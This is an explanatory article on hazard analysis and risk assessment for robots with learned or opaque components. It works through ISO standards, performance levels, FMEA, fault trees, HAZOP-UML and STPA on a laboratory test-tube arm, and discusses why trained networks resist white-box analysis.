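# Hazard analysis for robots with learned or opaque components

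## How a robot's hazards are identified before it is put to work

Hazard analysis is the search for the ways a machine could injure someone and the situations in which it would. Engineers do it while designing the machine. For a robot, they usually start with physical hazards such as a moving arm, a sharp gripper or a hot load. The analysis becomes a risk assessment when they also judge how severe and how probable each injury is, and whether they can accept that risk.

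Hazard analysis was developed for machines whose movements were programmed in advance. A conventional factory arm runs a program that the analyst can read. In many newer robots, part of the behaviour comes from a neural network trained on data or from a supplier's code that the team cannot open, so the analyst has no program to read for that part.

Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, describe a small laboratory robot arm that has learned to move a test tube from one position to another using four skills: move to the tube, pick, carry, and place. Suppose such an arm stands on a bench and carries tubes of chemicals from a rack to a holder while a technician works beside it. A camera detector from another firm locates the tubes, and a learned policy, a network that turns sensor readings into movements, drives the joints. The team building this robot cell cannot look inside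 the detector, and the policy has no hand-written rules.

### The ISO 12100 procedure

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2010), sets out the general procedure for machinery. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is any circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, acid in a test tube is a hazard even when the laboratory is empty. The hazardous situation begins when a technician leans over the holder, but no one is hurt unless a hazardous event also occurs, such as the tube slipping.

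ISO assumes that any hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm without protective measures. The designer therefore takes five actions in a fixed order.

1. **Set the limits of the machine.** These include its intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the designer did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about. They also cover who may come near (operators, cleaners, trainees, visitors), how far the machine can reach, and how long its parts last.
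2. **Identify the hazards and hazardous situations** over the machine's whole life.
3. **Estimate the risk** of each one.
4. **Evaluate it**, that is, decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. **Reduce it.** The designer first tries to change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, then adds guards and protective devices, and only then relies on warnings and instructions.

Hazard analysis covers the first two actions, and risk assessment covers the first four. After the fifth, the designer repeats the sequence, because a protective measure can create a new hazard.

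For the second action, *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, emphasizes the times when people work directly on the machine to set it up, teach it, clear faults or clean it. Teams can search for hazards using named techniques that range from checklists to tables of component failures. Hauke and colleagues also have the designer first estimate the risk of the machine without any protective measures, to determine how good the protection needs to be.

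The third action is often imprecise. Probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether a person could get out of the way. Numbers for these factors are scarce, and ISO accepts that many assessments can only be qualitative, using words such as "likely" instead of rates. ISO also warns designers not to treat a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk. This warning matters most for new kinds of robot, which have almost no accident record.

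The 2010 edition is still current. A revision that would add artificial intelligence received negative votes on its first two drafts, according to IBF Solutions' slides from April 2026, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). One objection concerns the fourth action, where the French side fears that a new term, "tolerable risk", would let manufacturers keep risks they could have reduced. A third draft went to ballot on 20 July 2026. According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), which reproduces the draft's opening pages, the scope now covers the main safety implications of machine learning, and the clause on identifying hazards mentions the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI. That phrase fits a system that keeps learning in service, but not the tube arm's policy, which stopped learning before delivery and may still be hard to predict.

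### Who does the analysis

A new robot arm has no gripper, task or surroundings, and ISO treats it as an incomplete machine. ISO 10218, the robot standard that builds on ISO 12100, therefore has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics*, sets requirements for the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the integrator, the firm that builds a working application out of a robot, tools, sensors and software, often all bought from others.

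*Risk Assessment*, a manual from Universal Robots, a maker of light robot arms, requires the integrator to assess the application before anyone powers it on for the first time. This falls to the integrator because safety depends on the tool, the obstacles and the neighbouring machines. Universal Robots can build in limits on force and speed, but it cannot know whether a customer's gripper will hold a sponge or a tube of acid. It gives integrators a starting list of hazards, including sharp edges on the tool, fractures from impact, wrongly set safety parameters, and items that fall or fly from the gripper after a poor grip or a power interruption.

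The user, here the laboratory, tells the designer how people will actually work with the cell, and later provides training, supervision and protective equipment. A laboratory that assembles its own cell is both user and integrator. Whoever integrates the cell is responsible for how parts made by others behave, including the detector in the tube arm.

ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, which sounds narrower than it is. ISO counts any workplace that keeps the public out, and names laboratories, warehouses and pharmaceutical plants along with factories. Part 2 adds that laboratory automation does not count as medical use. Both parts exclude, among others:

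- flying, underwater, military and medical robots;
- consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public;
- machines that lift or carry people.

ISO 10218 does not cover every hazard of the robots it applies to. If an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, for example, the standard does not deal with hazards from the platform's travel. On a plain reading, it would cover the arms of a humanoid in a warehouse but not its walking.

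ISO 10218, which applies to the tube arm, has another of these gaps. It excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. An integrator who follows it fully will therefore have dealt with the moving arm but not with what it carries. Hauke and colleagues say that the designer must always carry out the first two actions of ISO 12100, even where a product standard exists, because there is no other way to find what the product standard misses.

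### Performance levels

Much of a robot's protection depends on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a monitored speed limit. These are separate functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk. An emergency stop that fails once a year gives little protection to someone who leans into the cell every day, so engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, using performance levels from a to e. Level e allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. A function at level a can have nearly one in ten thousand hours, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial switches.

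| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running.

The designer finds the level a function needs by judging whether the likely injury is slight (S1) or serious (S2), whether exposure is rare (F1) or frequent (F2), and whether the person can probably avoid the harm (P1) or has little chance of doing so (P2). The mildest combination requires level a and the worst requires level e. A serious injury with rare exposure and little chance of avoiding the harm requires level d.

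To find the level a function achieves, the designer adds up the failure rates of the parts it depends on. Imagine a stop that a door switch triggers. Let the switch fail dangerously 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the logic 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ times, and each of the arm's six joint drives 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total is

0.5 + 0.6 + (6 × 0.5) = 4.1, that is, 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Each part alone falls within level e, but the stop as a whole reaches only level d. Hauke and colleagues therefore advise counting only the drives that endanger a person at a given spot, though on a single arm that usually means all of them.

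The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 gives default levels for the common functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop and for reduced speed, which may not exceed 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

All of these figures apply to the protective functions. The policy that carries the tubes performs the robot's task and has no performance level.

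### Where the learned components sit

A learned component is a part of the robot's software whose behaviour came from fitting it to data or rewards. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which sensors feed decision and control logic that commands the actuators. Learned components can be used at several points along that chain.

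Perception is the most familiar learned component. An object detector finds the position and type of each object in a camera image, after training on images in which people drew a box around every object and labelled it. A policy then turns what the robot senses into movements. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out movements, mostly in simulation, and receives higher scores for successful ones. The robot may also have a higher-level task planner, which breaks an instruction such as "move the blue-capped tubes" into a sequence of picks and places. A vision-language-action model combines all three functions in one large network that takes in images and words and outputs movements.

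A programmed part normally has a written description of what it should do, so the analyst can ask what happens when it does something else. Hazard analysis is harder for a learned component. The National Academies point out that the data specify what counts as correct, and that this specification always has gaps because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

### The test-tube arm assessed

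A first pass over the tube arm might produce this list.

| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Possible harm | How a learned part could bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving arm | Technician reaches across the bench | Bruise or fracture | Policy takes an unusual path |
| Closing gripper | Technician's hand is on the rack | Crushed finger | Detector reports a gloved finger as a tube |
| Chemical in the tube | Technician leans over the holder | Burn to skin or eyes | Detector misplaces the tube, so the gripper has it only by the rim |
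| Broken glass | Technician clears up a shattered tube | Cuts | Policy grips too hard |
| Two chemicals that react | Technician stands at the holder | Toxic fumes | Detector reports a full slot as empty, and the arm smashes one tube into another |
| Restart after a pause | Technician is refilling the rack | Blow to the hand | Detector reports the new tube, and the policy sets off |

For physical contact, as in the first two rows, ISO 10218-2 gives the integrator limits on force and pressure. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes a trapped hand, which cannot get away, from an arm that the robot merely pushes aside. The standard leaves the chemical row to the integrator, so that row should be analyzed in full.

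The integrator first rates the risk with no protection in place. The tubes are open glass and the acid is strong enough to damage an eye permanently, so the severity is S2. The technician collects finished tubes every ten minutes, so exposure is frequent and rated F2. A person at arm's length can't dodge a splash, so the possibility of avoidance is rated P2. The resulting risk is too high, and the integrator next looks for ways to reduce it.

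The integrator considers design changes first. A weaker acid would be best, but if the chemistry rules it out, the integrator can use capped plastic tubes, most of which will stay shut when dropped. The next step is to add safeguards, here a clear screen with a door between the arm and the technician, and a safety function that stops the arm whenever the door opens. With answers S2, F2 and P2, that stop needs level e. The default for a protective stop is only level d, but the integrator would be unwise to rely on it because the standard behind it does not cover acids. The stop worked out earlier, at 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, does not meet level e. The integrator can either buy better parts or fit a larger holder so that the technician opens the door only once a shift. The larger holder reduces exposure to F1, which lowers the requirement to level d, and the existing stop meets that.

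Repeating the analysis turns up a new hazard. If opening the door cuts all power, the gripper lets go and the tube falls while the technician's face is in the doorway. A gripper held shut by a spring prevents this. A tube may also have cracked in an earlier fall and spilled its contents on the bench behind the screen. A spill tray, goggles and a written instruction to look before reaching in all help.

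How much this matters depends on how often the arm drops a tube. The supplier may have failure rates for the gripper's motor and spring, but no comparable figure is supplied for how often the detector is off by two centimetres or the policy grips a tube badly. ISO allows a qualitative estimate where there is no number, so the integrator can rate a drop as "likely" and size the tray for a spill on every shift.

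## Hazard analysis by hand and its limits

The first list of hazards for the tube arm came from looking over the bench and thinking of what might go wrong. Such a list depends heavily on who makes it, so safety engineers have developed methods for examining a machine in a fixed order. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a part that breaks, a fault tree with an accident, HAZOP with a step of the machine's operation, and STPA with a command. In all four, people do the reasoning and use tables and diagrams to keep track of it.

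The examples below use the tube arm's cell as the integrator left it. The tubes are plastic and capped, a spring closes the gripper, and the technician opens the door in the screen about once a shift.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from single parts. As Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) describe it in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, the team lists the ways each part can fail and records the causes and effects of each failure. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

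The spring in the gripper might get this row, with scores made up for illustration:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper spring | Loses tension | Metal fatigue | Tube slips out and may spill acid | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

If the technician measures the grip at the start of each shift, the detection score might drop from 7 to 2, and the risk priority number would fall to 32.

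Multiplying the scores is hard to justify. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a study of the method in English hospitals, illustrates the problem. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, as does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severities by one point, the totals become 256 and 216, and the less severe failure ranks higher.

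This also happens in practice. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study at a British radiotherapy centre, the top-ranked failure was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily (5 × 8 × 10 = 400). It ranked above staff overriding a failed dose check (9 × 4 × 10 = 360), which the team had scored as much more severe. The S, F and P ratings that set a robot's performance level avoid this problem because the designer looks up their combination instead of multiplying them.

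FMEA also considers parts one at a time. Suppose the detector reports the position of a tube's cap, but the software that receives the report treats it as the position of the tube's middle. The gripper will close too high every time, although both parts do what their makers intended. The table has no row for this because neither part has failed. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes a version of FMEA for tasks shared by people and robots that partly closes this gap. The team lists the steps of the task instead of the parts, and asks at each step what mistake the robot, the person or the two together could make.

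### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. It runs in the opposite direction to FMEA. The analyst writes down an accident, asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each answer until the answers are simple events such as a broken part. The analyst joins events with "and" if all of them must happen, or with "or" if any one is enough.

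One branch for the tube arm could look like this:

- **Acid splashes the technician's face at the open door** if all of the following are true:
  - the tube falls, because the spring has lost tension *or* because the gripper has the tube only by the rim;
  - the cap comes off;
  - the technician is not wearing goggles.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the accident. This branch has two, one with the weak spring and one with the bad grip. Both contain the cap and the goggles, so improving either of those helps in both cases.

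With probabilities for the simple events, the tree also gives a probability for the accident. For rare events, an "or" adds and an "and" multiplies. (The earlier sum for the door stop was a tree of this kind, with one "or" over eight parts.) Suppose that, each time the technician opens the door, the chance of a fall from a weak spring is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a fall from a bad grip is 1 in 1,000. One cap in 50 comes off in a fall, and the technician forgets the goggles one time in 20. Then

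(0.00001 + 0.001) × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one splash per million door openings. With three shifts a day, that is one in roughly 900 years.

The bad grip accounts for 99% of this result, and the figure for the bad grip is a guess. The multiplication also assumes that the events are independent, and the tree does not show whether they are. A gripper that holds a tube by the rim pulls on the cap. If half the caps come off in such falls, the chance of a splash rises to 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.000025, or one splash in about 37 years.

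Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard or accident that the analyst has already identified, so it is better at explaining how an accident could happen than at finding new ones.

### HAZOP and its robot version

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a process step by step and combines each quantity, such as temperature or flow, with a list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "flow" and "reverse", the team asks what happens if the product runs backwards. The deviation does not have to come from a broken part, so HAZOP can cover cases that FMEA leaves out.

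For the tube arm, the guide word "early" and the skill "carry" might produce this row:

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Early | Arm sets off before the gripper has closed | Controller waits two seconds and does not check the gripper | Tube tips over or falls | Allow the arm to leave only when a sensor reports a closed gripper |

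In a chemical plant, the quantities to vary are fairly obvious. On a robot they are not, and the result depends on which ones the team picks. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard notation that software engineers use to describe a system. The diagrams show three things:

- the robot's tasks, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after each one;
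- the messages and physical contacts between person and robot, in order;
- the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

Each kind of element has its own list of guide words and their meanings. One of Guiochet's robots, MIRAS, is a motorized walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. Before it lifts a patient, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the movement and later sit the patient down. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition means the robot starts to lift on a low battery and stops halfway, and the patient may fall. The analyst therefore recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance. This task alone has nine conditions, so six guide words give the analyst 54 deviations to consider.

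On the tube arm, the skill "place" requires the slot to be empty. "Other than" means the cell judges this condition wrongly, so the arm pushes a tube into a full slot and may mix two chemicals. That hazard was already on the first list. "As well as" means the slot is empty but something unexpected is also true, such as a technician having left a pipette across the holder. The first list did not include this hazard.

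Guiochet reports the results for three robots. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI were research projects on mobile robots that have an arm and work among people in factories.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

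These totals cover the tasks and messages. For MIRAS, the analyst also went through 215 deviations in the operating modes, which led to further recommendations but no new hazards. Each study took one person less than half a month.

The share of deviations that the analyst could interpret ranges from 45% for PHRIENDS to 6% for SAPHARI, although Guiochet describes the three projects as similarly complex. A different person analysed each robot, so the difference could come from the robots or the analysts. The SAPHARI analyst interpreted the fewest deviations but listed the most hazards.

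A safety analyst and robotics experts had also used a simpler method for MIRAS, listing the hazards in a workshop, and their list contains six of the 16. HAZOP-UML produced all six and ten more, including a patient who falls without setting off an alarm. The comparison comes from the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML, and it would not reveal a hazard that both methods missed. One of the ten extra hazards, a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came from a single deviation, so the analyst would have missed it by passing over that one cell.

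Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover. Its diagrams also omit the surroundings, so an analyst may treat a task in bright light and the same task in dim light as identical. This omission is serious for a cell that finds its tubes with a camera.

### STPA

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the idea that accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed.

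The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured technician, and the dangerous states that could lead to them. (STPA calls these states hazards, though they are closer to what ISO calls hazardous situations.) Next comes a diagram of who or what controls what. In the tube cell, the technician starts a run, a controller selects a tube, and the policy commands the joints and the gripper. The camera and the joint sensors send information back. The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "open the gripper", they might be:

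| Problem with the command | What happens in the cell |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The gripper stays shut after placing, and the arm lifts the tube and the holder off the bench |
| It comes when it should not | The gripper opens during the carry, and the tube falls |
| It comes too early or too late | The gripper opens above the slot, and the tube drops and tips out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens only partway, and the tube catches on it as the arm leaves |

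Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur. For example, the gripper might open above the slot because the larger holder that the integrator fitted for safety is lower than the old one and the controller still has the old height. The arm would then release every tube too high, even though every part works. The analyst can then add a rule that the gripper may open only when a sensor in the slot detects the tube's weight.

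STPA is harder to apply to people because it represents them as controllers who give commands. Guiochet finds this representation unclear for close contact between humans and robots. A technician who leans into the doorway gives no command, so an analyst who looks only at commands could miss that movement.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of method to MammoBot, a prototype at the University of York. The robot uses two arms to hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. Some patients are too weak in the upper body to hold the position themselves, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. Most safety measures for industrial robots keep the machine away from people or limit contact, but this robot has to hold a person for the whole procedure.

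Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts worked on the analysis together, after consulting a charity for people with spinal injuries. They drew the procedure as a chain of actions and decisions, from starting the system to releasing the patient. At each point they applied the five guide words of SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems:

- **omission**, where something does not happen;
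- **commission**, where it happens when it should not;
- **early** and **late**;
- **value**, where a quantity such as a force or an angle is wrong.

Their table lists 77 deviations at 18 points, and they rated 33 of the deviations as high hazards. If the X-ray fires early, for example, the patient may still be moving. The image is then blurred, and the patient needs a second dose of radiation.

The team used STPA only for the actions of people. They identified 35 unsafe control actions by the radiographer or the patient, 19 of them rated high, and seven general errors that could occur at any stage. For example, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move away before the arms are back at rest. Treating a patient's movement as a control action is one way to address STPA's difficulty with people.

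In response to the results, the team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. One new requirement is that the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing and misread signals rather than broken parts.

Some of the remedies are weaker than they look. If the system detects the wrong posture, perhaps because of poor lighting, the table recommends that the radiographer confirm the posture. But the STPA results include a scenario in which the radiographer trusts the automation and accepts a posture too soon. The team rated that high as well, so the recommended check is itself likely to fail.

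The analysis is also based on a drawing of the procedure and on expert opinion, because no clinic uses the robot yet. The number of hazards it missed is unknown. It cannot show which method finds more hazards, because the team used SHARD for technical faults and STPA for human actions.

### What practitioners use

Few people who assess industrial robots seem to work this way. Huck interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry who had analysed robots that work alongside people, then surveyed another 28 online. Most followed the general procedure of ISO 12100 and European machinery law, and most kept their analysis in office software such as spreadsheets. About half used commercial risk assessment programs, but these mainly guide the user through the procedure and produce the paperwork.

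None of them used any of the newer methods Huck had reviewed, which include STPA, HAZOP-UML and the robot version of FMEA. HAZOP-UML was the best known, probably because HAZOP itself is well established. Few people knew the others, and many of those who did thought them unpromising. Almost everyone said experience and know-how mattered most. Most would have liked to simulate collisions, but fewer than half expected simulation to replace measurements on the real robot.

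The sample is small and comes from one country, and Huck warns against general conclusions. The survey first appeared in 2021, so practice may have changed since.

Experience and a checklist may well be enough for a simple cell, but Huck is concerned that they will not keep up as robots become more complex. Time is another obstacle. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants had no time. Half a month for a HAZOP-UML study is modest for a research project but a lot for an integrator who has a few weeks to deliver a cell.

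### How far two analyses of the same system agree

If these methods worked perfectly, two competent teams would produce the same list for the same system. The best evidence on whether they do comes from hospitals, where FMEA is common.

In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams broke the process into the same five main steps, and each found 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. The two lists together contained 83 different failures, so each team had found only 60% of them. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different ones first.

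The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two separate catches. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about

50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147,

which leaves 64 that neither team found. The real number could be higher, because both teams probably found the obvious failures and the hard ones remain uncounted. It could also be lower, if the teams described the same failure in different words and the comparison treated it as two.

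Shebl and colleagues later found direct evidence that the teams had missed important failures when they compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were doses that staff had failed to give. The sample is small and staff do not report everything, but a missed dose is not an obscure failure. HAZOP might have helped the teams find it, because its first guide word, "no", leads directly to "no dose". FMEA has no such prompts, so the teams had to rely on what came to mind.

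Individuals also score the same failures differently. At the radiotherapy centre, a facilitator drew up a list of 34 failures and sent it to each member of the team. For 17 of them, the members' scores for severity, frequency or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then met, dropped two failures, added four, and agreed on final scores, which do not show how much the members had disagreed.

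A robot cell has fewer people and more regular steps than a hospital ward, which could make agreement easier. But the hospital staff were analysing work they did every day, while an integrator often has to analyse a cell that has never run. A new cell also has no incident reports that could reveal the equivalent of a missed dose.

The choice of method matters too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA in an experiment with three groups of seven students. The groups analyzed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, after two hours of training in the method. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote down.

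| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA performed best, with its groups reporting 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups. Part of that lead reflects extra time, since the STPA groups took 23% longer and reported only about 10% more requirements per minute. The low result for fault trees is less surprising, because a fault tree analyzes one accident at a time.

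The experiment also had only one group try each method on each system, so a single strong group could shift the averages. The researchers counted requirements, but a long list can still miss an important hazard. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement twice if it was found with two methods. If so, the shares don't show how much the lists overlapped.

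Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also mention a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson developed STPA, so, as with HAZOP-UML, the comparison was made by the method's developer.

The hospital results are a good reason for an integrator to have two people analyse a cell separately before they compare notes. In the antibiotics study, a second team raised the number of failures found from 50 to 83. A joint meeting from the start would probably have found fewer, because people who hear each other's ideas tend to follow them.

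### Language models as assistants

A second analyst takes time, and a language model takes much less. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that language models do much of the routine work in STPA while people make the decisions. Its example is an app that recommends hiking trails, and it uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones now far outperform.

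The model first helped list 20 groups of people and organizations with a stake in the app, and then 145 losses they could suffer. From these it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising. It also suggested 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard the researchers followed up.

Some of the output was useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of many of the hazards themselves, such as an app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Other entries are harder to accept as hazards. For example, the entry that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing feature, not a source of harm.

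Merging can also hide differences between hazards. On average, each of the 50 final hazards stands for 23 original ones. The entry about trails combines damage to a fragile landscape with danger to hikers, but a storm warning would help only the hikers. On the tube arm, a merged entry such as "gripper releases tube at wrong time" could cover both a weak spring and a wrong holder height, which need different fixes.

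The example shows that a model can quickly produce many candidate hazards. Hong and colleagues did not compare its list with one that experts had made independently, so it is unclear how many real hazards the model missed or how many it made up. They treat the model inside the trail app as an unreliable part that can fail to follow instructions and present false information as fact. A model that helps with the analysis can make the same mistakes, and they leave it to the developers to judge which suggestions are relevant.

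An integrator could use a model in a more limited way, to draft a row for each combination of guide word and skill. The standard HAZOP list has 11 guide words and the tube arm has four skills, so the integrator would have 44 rows to check against the actual cell. This would guard against gaps like the one the hospital teams left, where nobody asked what happens if a step does not take place. It would not reveal the wrong holder height unless someone had included the new holder in the model's input.

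The antibiotics study would make a good test of such an assistant. A researcher could give a model the same description of the process, count how many of the 83 failures it lists, and see whether it includes the missed doses. The researcher would also have to check any additional failures with hospital staff, since some might be real failures that both teams overlooked.

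## What makes a component a black box

All four hand methods draw on what the team knows about the cell. For example, a spring gets a row in the FMEA table because someone knows it can lose tension. According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of every aspect of the system. The team lacks that knowledge for some components.

A component is a black box if the team can observe its outputs but cannot use its inner workings to predict them. A white-box method relies on a description of those inner workings. Grimmeisen and colleagues hold that classical risk assessment cannot adequately describe a black-box robot policy. How much of the analysis fails depends on why the component is opaque.

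### Three kinds of opacity

Suppose the gripper on the tube arm comes with compiled control software. Its programmers know how it works, but the maker keeps the source code private. The integrator cannot list the program's modules for an FMEA, and a fault tree has to stop at "gripper opens by mistake" because the causes below that event are in the code. The maker could fill both gaps by doing the analysis itself or by showing the code to an outside assessor. Even without the maker's help, engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer ordinary software and trace a decision back to its cause, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) points out. (The text is identical to an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469.)

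The arm's learned policy is opaque for a different reason. The team can read every weight (each number that training adjusted), but this tells them very little about how the arm will behave. The robot policy π0.5, a vision-language-action model, has about three billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 95 years and still wouldn't show when the arm will drop a tube. In FMEA, the team lists the ways each part can fail, but a single weight has no function of its own that could fail.

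HAZOP still works on the steps of the task, because analysts can consider what happens if the arm starts early without looking inside the policy. However, the column for possible causes stays mostly empty. STPA loses its final step, which is to identify why an unsafe command might occur. Remedies are also harder to check. In ordinary software, engineers can usually test each protective measure separately, but the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that adding training examples to prevent one kind of bad grip may also affect the measures against other risks.

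Suppose the cell's task planner is a large model on a supplier's servers. The supplier withholds the network and could not explain it anyway. It can also replace the network overnight, in which case the integrator's tests from last week were run on a planner that is no longer in use. Engineers should analyse the impact of any change and recheck every part it affects, but they can only start if someone tells them about it.

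A contract that fixes the version would help, and so would a local copy. The server could also provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed network. According to *NanoZK* (2026), checking one such proof for a network about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would take roughly six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 processor threads. That is fast enough for spot checks but too slow for checking every command to a moving arm. The proof also would not show whether the agreed network is safe.

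The tube detector is opaque both because its supplier withholds the weights and because it is a trained network. Even if the supplier handed over the weights, the integrator would have the same problem with the detector as with the policy.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating a trained network as a black box goes like this:

1. White-box analysis needs a description of how the component responds to its inputs.
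2. A trained network has no such description shorter than the network itself.
3. Therefore, the analyst can only observe what it does.

Premise 1 is true, but the description can leave out a lot of detail, such as the atomic structure of the gripper's spring. If someone could show that the policy never commands a speed above 250 millimetres per second near the door, the integrator could use that limit without knowing how the policy chooses its path.

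Premise 2 is false if taken literally. Engineers often shrink networks by deleting weights or by training a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and the result may work almost as well, though it is no easier to understand. Even decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, can become too complex to follow. The premise is more plausible if it means that no description is both short enough for a person to use and accurate enough to predict dangerous behaviour.

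*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows how hard it is to shorten the description of a policy while preserving its behaviour. The researchers simplified the internal signals of the policy π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks signals down into features that people can often recognize. In one version, they averaged the signals over the 50 positions that make up a planned movement. By the usual measure, the simplified signals still captured more than 95% of the variation in the data the autoencoder was fitted to. But when the researchers put the simplified signals back into the policy, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Keeping the 50 positions separate preserved the behaviour but made the description longer.

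The conclusion does not follow even from the stronger version of premise 2. Black-box testing, which only observes the component's responses, is always possible, but researchers can also alter signals inside a network to see their effects, or prove limits on its outputs.

### Evidence that engineers accept for bought parts

Safety practice allows integrators to use parts they have never seen inside, such as door switches, based on a specification, a supplier's safety manual, failure-rate data or a record of use. Each of these is harder to obtain for a trained network.

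An engineer can specify the switch by stating when it must open. It is harder to write such a specification for a network, which is guided mainly by its training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians, for which someone would have to define every case, including a person in a wheelchair. Some existing standards specify person detection more narrowly, through measurable requirements such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a tolerance. These requirements apply whether or not the software uses machine learning.

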